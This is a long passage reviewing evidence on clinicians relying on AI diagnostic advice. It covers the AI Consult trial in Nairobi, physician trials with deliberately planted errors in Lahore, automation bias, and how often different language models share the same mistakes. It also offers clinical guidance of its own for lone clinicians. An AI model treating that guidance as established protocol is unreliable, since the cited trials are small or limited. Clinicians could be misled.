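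Clinicians with AI Consult spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so AI Consult did not noticeably slow clinicians down.

### A thousand red alerts

In the trial's review of 1,000 red alerts, the experts rated 91.8% of the AI's responses definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe.

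They thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. That figure could suggest that clinicians override good advice most of the time, but the breakdown is more complicated:

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Response justified | Response unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

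Most of the unjustified responses (487 of 716) came from clinicians who followed part of the advice. For example, a clinician might add the test that the AI recommended but keep the wrong antibiotic. Clinicians rejected the advice outright less often, but the experts thought this was a mistake in 214 of 232 cases.

Clinicians rejected unsafe advice more often than other advice, turning down 17 of the 42 unsafe responses (40%) and 215 of the other 958 (22%). If they had followed every red alert in full, they would have accepted those 17 unsafe responses, but also the 215 others, nearly all of which the experts considered sound. Based on these numbers, clinicians in clinics like Penda's should lean toward following a red alert.

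The numbers don't justify following every alert automatically. One unsafe response could do more harm than many ignored suggestions about history-taking, and the panel did not trace these decisions to patients' outcomes. The experts worked from the records afterwards, so they may not have known what the clinician knew in the room, such as that the patient couldn't afford the test, or that she had examined the chest without writing it down. They also read the AI's reasoning before judging her response, which may have influenced them.

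Red alerts are also an unusual sample of AI advice. They appear only when the model finds a serious problem with the clinician's plan, so the clinician was already more likely to be mistaken in these cases. The review does not cover the problems that AI Consult missed when it showed a green check mark.

### Harmful advice and inertia

In a safety review of Penda's earlier AI Consult button, Agweyu and colleagues had physicians compare clinicians' notes from before and after the AI's answer. The physicians found a safety concern in 37% of the initial notes, most often an inappropriate drug or a missing diagnosis, and a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of the AI's answers. On the face of it, the model was much safer than the clinicians using it.

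But harmful recommendations were more likely than helpful ones to end up in the final notes. Of the 115 harmful answers, 67 (58%) appeared there in whole or in part, while clinicians acted on the AI's advice in only 22% of the cases where it could have removed or reduced a risk in their own notes. If clinicians do choose bad advice over good, relying on the AI would be dangerous even when it is usually right.

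At least part of the gap has a less alarming explanation, since a clinician who left her notes unchanged whether or not the AI objected would contribute to both figures. When the researchers re-examined the 37 answers with major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement. In most, the AI had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If she then changed nothing, the wrong treatment stayed in the notes and she appeared to have followed harmful advice. She had ignored good advice if the AI did object to a wrong treatment and she still changed nothing.

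That explanation doesn't make the harm any smaller. A clinician who never changes her plan in response to the AI gets no protection from it, and she may feel more certain because it flagged no problem. The follow-up found no patients harmed by the AI's recommendations, but it reviewed past records without a comparison group, and clinicians may have pressed the button mainly for their harder cases.

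### How far the trial applies to isolated clinicians

The clinical officers in the AI Consult trial worked in city clinics with colleagues in the same building, and their organization regularly audits their cases and gives them feedback. The comparison group therefore had much more support than a clinical officer working alone in a one-room clinic. The Lahore control group had ordinary online references. The old submarine trial did compare medics working alone with and without a computer program, but it collected too few cases to be useful.

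It is hard to tell whether the AI would help more or less in a weaker clinic. Agweyu and colleagues suggest it might help more, because Penda's high standards left less room for improvement. That is plausible for an officer who has forgotten a guideline. But clinicians at Penda also had laboratories, medicines and somewhere to refer patients, so they could act on the advice, whereas correct advice to order a blood count is no use in a clinic that can't do one.

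The researchers had good reasons to exclude patients who needed immediate stabilization or referral on arrival, but this leaves out the emergencies in which an isolated practitioner most needs advice and has the least time to check it. Also, only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital, far too few to show whether AI Consult causes rare but catastrophic harm.

The trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and current models are much stronger. Clinicians in the trial were also free to ignore the AI's advice, and they often ignored at least part of it. A proper test of this view would need a trial in which one group was asked to follow the AI on certain tasks unless they had a specific reason not to.

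### Working out who does better

A clinician could try to find out from her own cases whether she or the AI does better. The informative cases are those in which they disagreed and one of them later proved right. Suppose the AI is right in 70% of these. Before concluding that it really is better, she might ask for a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if they were equally good:

- With 10 cases, the AI would have to be right in at least 9. The chance of this is about 15%.
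- With 50 cases, it would have to be right in at least 33. The chance of this is about 78%.

Ten cases would therefore usually leave her unsure, even though the AI is considerably better. If she disagrees with it about 100 patients a year and learns the correct answer for a quarter of them, she needs two years to collect 50 cases. By then the company will probably have changed the model. The 50 cases would also mix chest pain with rashes and fevers, although under the framework she has to compare herself with the AI on each separately.

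A clinician's confidence in her own judgment is not a reliable guide to when to rely on the AI. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues describe a Google study in which nurse practitioners and physician associates with AI help appeared to do better than more highly trained doctors. The doctors were more confident in their own plans but performed no better.

So a lone clinician has to apply the framework more roughly. For recalling guidelines, listing possible causes and spotting gaps in a plan, published studies give her good reason to think the AI will often do better than she does, at least if she has entered the findings correctly. She should reject its advice on these tasks only for a specific reason, such as a finding it didn't have or a drug she can't get, and not just because the advice didn't seem necessary. For anything that depends on how the patient looks, feels or behaves,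 she should trust her own examination and treat the AI's answer as a suggestion. Where she can't tell whether she or the AI is better, she can compare what could go wrong if she follows the advice with what could go wrong if she ignores it.

A case that NPR reported shows how unequal those consequences can be. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told NPR that without the alert she would have sent him home.

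One remembered success is not evidence that the tool saves lives, and there is no count of the healthy hearts examined after similar alerts. But Njeri didn't need to know whether the AI was generally better than she was at assessing babies, because following the alert took a minute with a stethoscope and ignoring it could have left a serious defect untreated.

Advice to do less needs more scrutiny. If the alert had described a fast heart rate as normal with a fever and listening as unnecessary, Njeri would have saved a minute by following it and missed the murmur. A clinician working alone can usually accept a suggestion to examine something, repeat a measurement or run a cheap test without deciding whether she or the AI is the better diagnostician. She should be much slower to accept a suggestion to cancel a test, or reassurance about a finding that worries her.

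Even quick suggestions take time, however. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves about ten minutes for each. She finds the AI's recommendations helpful only about half the time, though seldom wrong. She has time to follow one suggestion that takes a minute, but not five such suggestions for the same patient.

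## Whether a clinician working alone notices wrong advice

A clinician can safely accept some of an AI system's suggestions and question others only if she can tell when one is wrong. People who rely mainly on her own checks to catch errors assume that she usually can. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving doctors advice with deliberate errors and by observing how doctors responded when an AI system made its own mistakes.

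### Errors planted on purpose

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore, which had found a large benefit from GPT-4o in an earlier trial, ran another between June and August 2025 to see what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, as in the earlier trial. They had 75 minutes for six written cases. Each came with a ChatGPT recommendation, which they could read or ignore, and they could also use their ordinary references.

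The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration (MedPath, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*), the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but a trained doctor should be able to identify them. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

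| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages hide a larger drop on the flawed cases, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the second group's accuracy *x* on the three flawed ones follows from its average:

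- (84.9% + *x*) / 2 = 73.3%
- *x* = 61.7%, or about 23 points below the group with error-free advice

The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The two measures in the table overlap a good deal because the registered scoring gave the first diagnosis up to 18 points and every other item at most one. An earlier plan, in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the first diagnosis only two points. The gap in diagnostic accuracy might have been smaller under that plan.

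### Whether flawed AI is worse than none

The planted-error trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that physicians would have done better without the flawed advice. In the Lahore group's earlier trial, physicians without AI scored 42.6%, far below the 73.3% in the planted-error trial. The participants differed, and the cases may have too, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the three good recommendations could easily have helped more than the three bad ones hurt.

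Other studies do include a comparison without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The overall effect of AI advice therefore depends on how often it is wrong.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues can be used to estimate that effect because the model itself made the errors. The researchers had told the physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks. Physicians switched to the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64.3%) where they were initially wrong and the AI was right. They gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions (35.4%) where the AI was wrong.

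Let *p* be the share of these disagreements in which the AI is right. The gains and losses from its advice balance when:

- *p* × 0.643 = (1 − *p*) × 0.354
- *p* = 0.354 / 0.997, or about 36%

The AI was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements (78%), so its advice improved accuracy even though physicians gave up about a third of the correct answers it contradicted. That one-third estimate is based on only 48 decisions about multiple-choice questions, but the result shows that clinicians can miss many of a tool's errors and still do better with it. They would do worse if they used it mainly for questions that they usually get right and it usually gets wrong.

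Errors of omission may be more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% on the same kind of case without AI. Although the study was small and its test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, it directly compared reading with and without AI. A green check mark in a clinic's software could have a similar effect, though this is an inference.

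### An AI that listens to the consultation

Written cases leave out most of what happens in a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which 13 family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with GPT-4o playing the patient. The doctors worked from home and could ask for examination findings and simple bedside tests, but not scans or laboratory results.

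In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant made by Medsys AI listened to the conversation. It displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and examinations. In the other 120, the doctors had no assistant. They could not use outside references in any of the consultations, which would be unusual in Madrid but is closer to working conditions on a ship.

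The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was correct in 57.0% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

The assistant also ran in the background during the 120 consultations in which the doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could estimate how often a doctor would make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the doctor could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if not. The adjusted gap was 17.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), which may indicate over-reliance but isn't conclusive.

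The 40% figure is a reason for caution about studies that treat every match between a doctor's wrong diagnosis and an AI system's as automation bias. Doctors often reach the same wrong diagnosis without having seen the system's answer, so these studies will exaggerate the bias. But shared mistakes are the hardest for a clinician working alone to notice, and the Madrid assistant could easily make the same mistake as the doctor because it heard only the conversation.

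The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases. With it, accuracy was 43.9 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases but 7.7 points lower in the easiest. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these results as exploratory, with good reason. They classified a case as easy or hard by how well doctors had done on it without AI, so a run of lucky guesses could make a case look easy and the assistant look harmful. If the loss on easy cases is real, a doctor should be reluctant to give up an obvious diagnosis for a rarer one that a chatbot suggests.

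At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Medsys AI. The assistant used GPT-4o models, which are now old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the study can't show whether doctors would notice a larger share of them.

### Experience and training

The best-known experiment on the effect of clinicians' experience predates the use of language models in clinics. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports on 27 radiologists who graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

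| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped considerably, but even these five radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

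These percentages don't apply directly to a working clinic. The AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than with tools in clinical use. Such frequent errors exaggerate how often a doctor would be misled in a normal week. They might also make each error easier to notice, because someone who sees a bad suggestion every few minutes has reason to be suspicious. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so some of their 80% accuracy may have come from following correct suggestions.

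A trial of an actual AI system for lung pathology produced much smaller numbers. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI help in 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But these are shares of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so they don't measure how often users accept its wrong answers. A tool that is wrong in 1% of cases would mislead its users in only 0.5% of cases even if they accepted half of its errors.

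Long experience may not protect a clinician working alone from wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists in the experiment had spent years on the exact task it tested, but a village doctor with thirty years in practice is closer to the inexperienced group when she asks about a drug she has never prescribed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often than others did. The Madrid assistant appeared to help the weakest doctors most, so the doctors who benefit most from AI advice may also be the most easily misled by it.

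Training seems to offer partial protection. The planted-error trial can't measure its effect, because everyone in it had taken the course, but it shows that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), an aviation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The study is old and isn't about doctors, but the result makes sense, because when a system fails to flag a problem, there is nothing on the screen to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that the Lahore group has since had some success with warning signals beside the AI's answer.

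Clinicians may also struggle to tell whether AI advice has made their diagnoses better or worse. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change. They could apparently tell that the AI had affected their answers, but not whether it had improved them.

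### What makes a mistake harder or easier to notice

Fatigue probably makes wrong advice harder to notice, but most of the available evidence is about workload. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites similar evidence that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under mental strain. In Madrid, the assistant's benefit looked smaller when doctors had seen more patients in the previous two hours, but that could be due to chance. No doctor in these AI trials was treating a real patient at the end of a night on call, so applying the results to an exhausted clinician is an inference.

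Fluent wording probably also makes wrong advice harder to notice. A language model can present a wrong diagnosis as confidently as a right one, so a clinician can't rely on the clumsy phrasing that might reveal a junior colleague's uncertainty. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias worse. A good test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in confident and hesitant wording. The results on explanations and citations suggest that presentation matters, but a citation also adds apparent evidence, so its effect can't be attributed to wording alone.

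A long run of good answers is also likely to make clinicians less careful. A doctor who has checked two hundred doses and found them all correct will be tempted to skip the next check. The direct evidence for this effect is weak. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order made no difference to whether they accepted later ones. This is evidence against a simple effect of recent experience, but a single experiment can hardly reproduce a year of reliable service. The mammography study can't either, since it gave only ten correct suggestions before the errors began.

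A clinician is probably more likely to notice wrong advice if she can check it against the patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. A computer's reading of an electrocardiogram is relatively easy to verify, because the clinician can look at the tracing herself. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in one study accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. They evidently caught most of the errors, but 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting.

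Most trials of language models used written cases, so a doctor who doubted the advice had no patient to examine. A clinician who is with the patient might therefore notice more errors than the trials suggest. A ship's medic can press on the same abdomen every two hours to see whether the pain has moved, though a therapist may have to wait a week to ask a client another question. Being able to check again helps only if something prompts the clinician to do it, and an AI answer that agrees with her first impression won't prompt her.

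She should also repeat the examination rather than search her memory. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots using airline-style automation and found that they sometimes remembered seeing expected cues that weren't there. A doctor who has just read "muscle strain" might likewise remember the two calves as equal in size without having measured them. Nobody seems to have tested this with clinical AI.

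### Whether a colleague would notice more

Doctors in several of these studies worked alone with an AI system, or were at least told to. No published study seems to compare clinicians who use AI alone with those who use it and can also ask a colleague, so there is no good estimate of how many more errors clinicians would catch with a colleague's help.

The closest evidence comes from aviation, and it gives little support for relying on a colleague as the main safeguard. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from the automation and to miss a problem it failed to flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concludes that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

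A medical colleague could still do better than a second crew member, because the colleague doesn't have to look at the same screen, as long as he gives his diagnosis before the clinician mentions the AI's. The colleague can be wrong too, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

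Working alone might make some clinicians more careful, since they can't assume that someone else will catch a mistake. Dratsch suggested to the RSNA that feeling accountable could reduce automation bias. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. It is unknown whether working alone produces this sense of accountability or only more stress.

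A trial could give every clinician the same AI system and let a randomly chosen half phone a colleague. Suppose clinicians working alone accept 35% of wrong answers and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 20%. A standard calculation gives about 135 wrong answers per group, or more if each clinician contributes several. Each group would need about 270 cases if every second case contained an error, as in the flawed half of the Lahore trial, and about 5,400 if one case in forty contained a serious error. Planting frequent errors keeps the trial small, but clinicians who see an error in every second case may become much more suspicious than they would be in practice.

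## Whether a second AI system can stand in for a colleague

A clinician who can't phone a colleague can ask a second AI system to check the first one's advice in a few minutes, at any hour. This resembles getting a second opinion, but it helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both leave out the same test, the clinician ends up more confident in a dangerous plan.

### Three ways to get another answer

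The quickest way to get a second AI opinion is to ask the same model again in a new chat. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models gave inconsistent answers to identical questions, and in which reordering the facts of a case changed their accuracy. A clinician who gets a different answer learns that the first was unreliable, but if the answer is the same she learns very little, because a gap in a model's training affects every chat. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, on four sets of estimation questions, the errors in two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. For two different models, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.60.

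A clinician can also ask the model to criticize its own answer. This may turn up something it left out, but models do not reliably detect whether a plan is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes tests with pairs of clinical texts, one correct and one containing an error. Models could locate the relevant passage and still give the same verdict on both versions. A clinician who asks whether anything is wrong with a plan may therefore get the same objections whether or not the plan is sound.

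The third way is to ask a model from another developer, which may not have the same gaps. The protection this gives depends on how often both models are wrong on the same cases.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose each of two models leaves out a needed test with probability *p*. Score an omission as 1 and a correct plan as 0, and let *r* be the correlation between the two models' scores:

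- Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so their covariance is *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).
- The probability that both leave out the test is *p* × *p* plus the covariance, or *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If each model leaves out the test in 10% of the cases that need it, the results are:

| Correlation | Both leave it out | Only one leaves it out | Share of matching plans that lack the test |
|---|---|---|---|
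| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If two models' mistakes are unrelated, their agreement is strong evidence that the plan includes what it should. But if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, agreement lowers the risk of an omission only from 10% to 6%.

The chance that the second model includes a test the first one left out is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). That is 90% with no correlation (*r* = 0) and 45% with a correlation of 0.5.

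### How often models make the same mistake

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, could pick the better answer in 400 pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The formula gives a similar result. With *p* at 8% and *r* at 0.56, two models both err in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors are unrelated. A second model would then catch about 40% of the first one's errors.

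In two studies, using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did (average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40, respectively). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. That figure was only about two percentage points higher when both models came from the same company. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

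Much weaker models do make different mistakes. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. But the weaker models were right only 66% of the time, so most of their disagreements with a leading model would have been false alarms.

The company's name is also a poor guide to how similar two models' answers will be. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* compared ten model versions on ambiguous cases. Two versions from Mistral agreed hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.01), while the advanced versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT agreed closely (0.84). Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested another measure of similarity on 38 models. They compressed two models' writing together to measure how much structure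 it shared, which a clinician can't do on her phone. They found fewer shared wrong answers among the pairs with the least structure in common.

Some pairs of models make errors that are much less correlated. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 non-medical tasks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation between two models' errors evidently varies with the kind of question.

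Medical measurements are scarce. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, GPT-5.1 got 5 of 233 exam questions wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 got 8 and Gemini 3 Pro got 9. The researchers concluded that the models' error patterns diverge, particularly those of Claude and Gemini, but their significance tests imply that both models shared most of GPT-5.1's errors. Claude made three more errors than GPT-5.1. Assuming the usual exact test, the reported *p*-value of 0.375 fits only if Claude alone missed four questions, GPT-5.1 alone missed one, and both missed another four. The same reasoning gives four shared errors for GPT-5.1 and Gemini. A doctor who checked GPT-5.1's answers with either model would have caught one of its five errors. The correlation between errors is about 0.6 for both pairs, close to the figure for the newer models, though five errors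 are far too few for a firm estimate.

A colleague's errors are probably less correlated with the first model's than a second model's would be, but the evidence comes from forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If a colleague also missed 10% of errors and the correlation with the AI were 0.2, the colleague would catch 72% of what the AI missed. Nobody seems to have measured that correlation for clinicians, and it may well be higher than 0.2, because models learn from text that doctors wrote. In the Madrid consultations, doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without having seen its answer.

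### Severe errors in medical advice

The largest test of how harmful these mistakes could be is NOHARM, a set of cases based on eConsults that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 cases from ten specialties and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic.

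Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 (a good answer should not include it) to 9 (a good answer should include it). An error of omission or commission counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

The first version, from December 2025, tested 31 models and compared them with only ten physicians. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and 76.6% of the severe errors were omissions. The version revised in mid-2026 focuses on 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Every system did better than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

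The four clinical tools did better than the general chatbots. In *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS claims first place and the 2.9% figure for its own tool, which belongs to the German reference that many of the Heidelberg trainees used. However, Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the four tools, so this ranking isn't a sound basis for choosing among them.

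The error rates may be somewhat too high, because an AI system graded the answers and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases were also puzzling outpatient problems, mostly not urgent, and the specialists who rated them worked mainly at academic hospitals, which have far more tests available than a one-room clinic. But the finding about omissions still matters for choosing a second model, because its main purpose is to add what the first one left out.

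### When models review one another

Wu and colleagues also had leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise answers to these cases. Depending on the run, a model revised its own answer, revised a different model's answer, or combined several independent answers into one.

Models scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher when they revised a different model's answer than when they revised their own, on a measure that combines correctness and completeness. The choice of final reviewer made a bigger difference, and some combinations did no better than the best model alone. A weak model that edits a strong model's plan can remove good advice. These results favor consulting a model from a second developer, but the gain is small, as one would expect if leading models share many of their mistakes.

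The clinician may herself be a useful check on the AI. In the same study, 101 American physicians each worked on six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still worse than those of many AI systems working alone. When they used the chatbot, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and sending more wasn't associated with better plans. When Wu and colleagues added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' own plans, the combined plans scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's, evidently because each had included things the other left out. A clinician who merges her own written plan with one model's advice may therefore get much of the benefit of consulting a second model.

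Another way to use several AI opinions is to have one model play several specialists. *AI Consilium* tests this with 300 difficult published cases. The researchers set aside 190 of them for the final comparison of eight models. For each case, a model took on between one and five roles, such as cardiologist or neurologist, and wrote a separate opinion in each. In those roles, it then voted on a joint report and revised it for up to five rounds.

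The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five measures applied to both. GPT-5.6 Sol scored best and needed the fewest rounds to reach consensus. But the same model played every role in a case, so quick consensus is weak evidence that the report is right. The joint reports also drew on many more attempts at the problem, and the study doesn't separate the effect of those extra attempts from the effect of discussion. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the eight AI models being compared. A clinician who tells a chatbot to answer as a cardiologist and then as a neurologist may get a more complete plan, but both answers come from the same model.

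### A traffic light from three models

One trial has tested whether other models can help physicians notice bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), Qazi's group in Lahore gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the group's earlier trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

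Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, to give them realistic expectations, and a warning signal for each case. The signal was an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average rating from three models of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference on the three sound cases, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points.

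This is the strongest evidence that a second model can protect patients from the first one's errors, but it probably shows the method at its best. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three checking models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models are more likely to make it too and give the advice a green light. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model to grade another. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell how much the traffic light contributed.

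A fairer trial would use errors the model made on its own. It would also show whether physicians become less careful when the second system approves a wrong answer, which could happen often in practice.

### Every model reads the same notes

Even two models with unrelated mistakes would depend on the same history and examination, entered by the same person. Suppose the woman of 58 with a new headache also has pain in her jaw when she chews, a typical sign of giant cell arteritis. If the clinician never asked about the pain, it will not be in the notes that either model receives. A model may still suggest the disease because of her age, but it will have less evidence that the case is urgent.

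If the notes omit the decisive finding in 5 of every 100 cases, adding more models that read the same notes can't supply it. A colleague on the phone also has only the clinician's description, but he may hear hesitation in her voice and ask how the patient looks. On the submarines, the corpsmen's agreement with the program would have been no more informative if three programs had read the same data sheet.

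A second AI model can help to some extent by suggesting questions for the clinician to ask the patient. This is a better use of the model than having it approve a finished plan, because the patient's answers are new information.

### Choosing the cases

Consulting a second model is worth the time when a mistake could cause serious harm, the question calls for judgement, and no colleague can answer soon enough. It is also worthwhile when the first model's answer seriously conflicts with the clinician's own note. If the patient is getting worse quickly, the clinician should treat the patient and call for help first.

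A formulary, not a second model, is the right tool for checking a dose or an interaction, because it is quicker and doesn't share the models' mistakes. A second model is more useful for finding what a plan has left out.

A clinician should choose the second tool before she needs it, and it should be about as good as the first. She should also find out which company's model it runs on, since a medical app may use the same model as her usual chatbot. For example, the AI Consult software in Nairobi and the PreA chatbot in China both ran on OpenAI models. A general chatbot and a clinical tool that searches guidelines are a sensible pair, given how well such tools did in NOHARM. However, nobody seems to have tested whether they share fewer errors.

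### Asking without revealing the first answer

A model that sees an earlier answer tends to repeat it, just as models tend to repeat a clinician's own diagnosis. The second model therefore has to answer before it sees the first one's plan:

1. The clinician rechecks the finding that matters most and asks the patient one more question, so that the second model gets better information than the first did.
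2. She opens a new chat and enters her own notes, not the first model's summary. She leaves out the patient's name, her own diagnosis and the AI's.
3. She asks an open question, such as "What could explain this?" rather than "Could this be migraine?"
4. She asks for fixed headings: possible diagnoses, dangerous conditions to rule out today, missing questions and examinations, treatment, and reasons to refer. In *AI Consilium*, reports in a structured format scored higher on management than free-form ones (2.74 and 2.44 out of 3), and headings also make two answers easier to compare.
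5. After reading the answer, she pastes in the first plan without saying where it came from, and asks what it leaves out and what in it could harm this patient.

Wu and colleagues measured a small gain from using a second model as a reviewer. The last step does this, but only after the second model has given its own answer. Nobody seems to have tested the five steps together. They should take about five minutes, so the clinician will have to reserve them for a few patients.

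### When the answers differ

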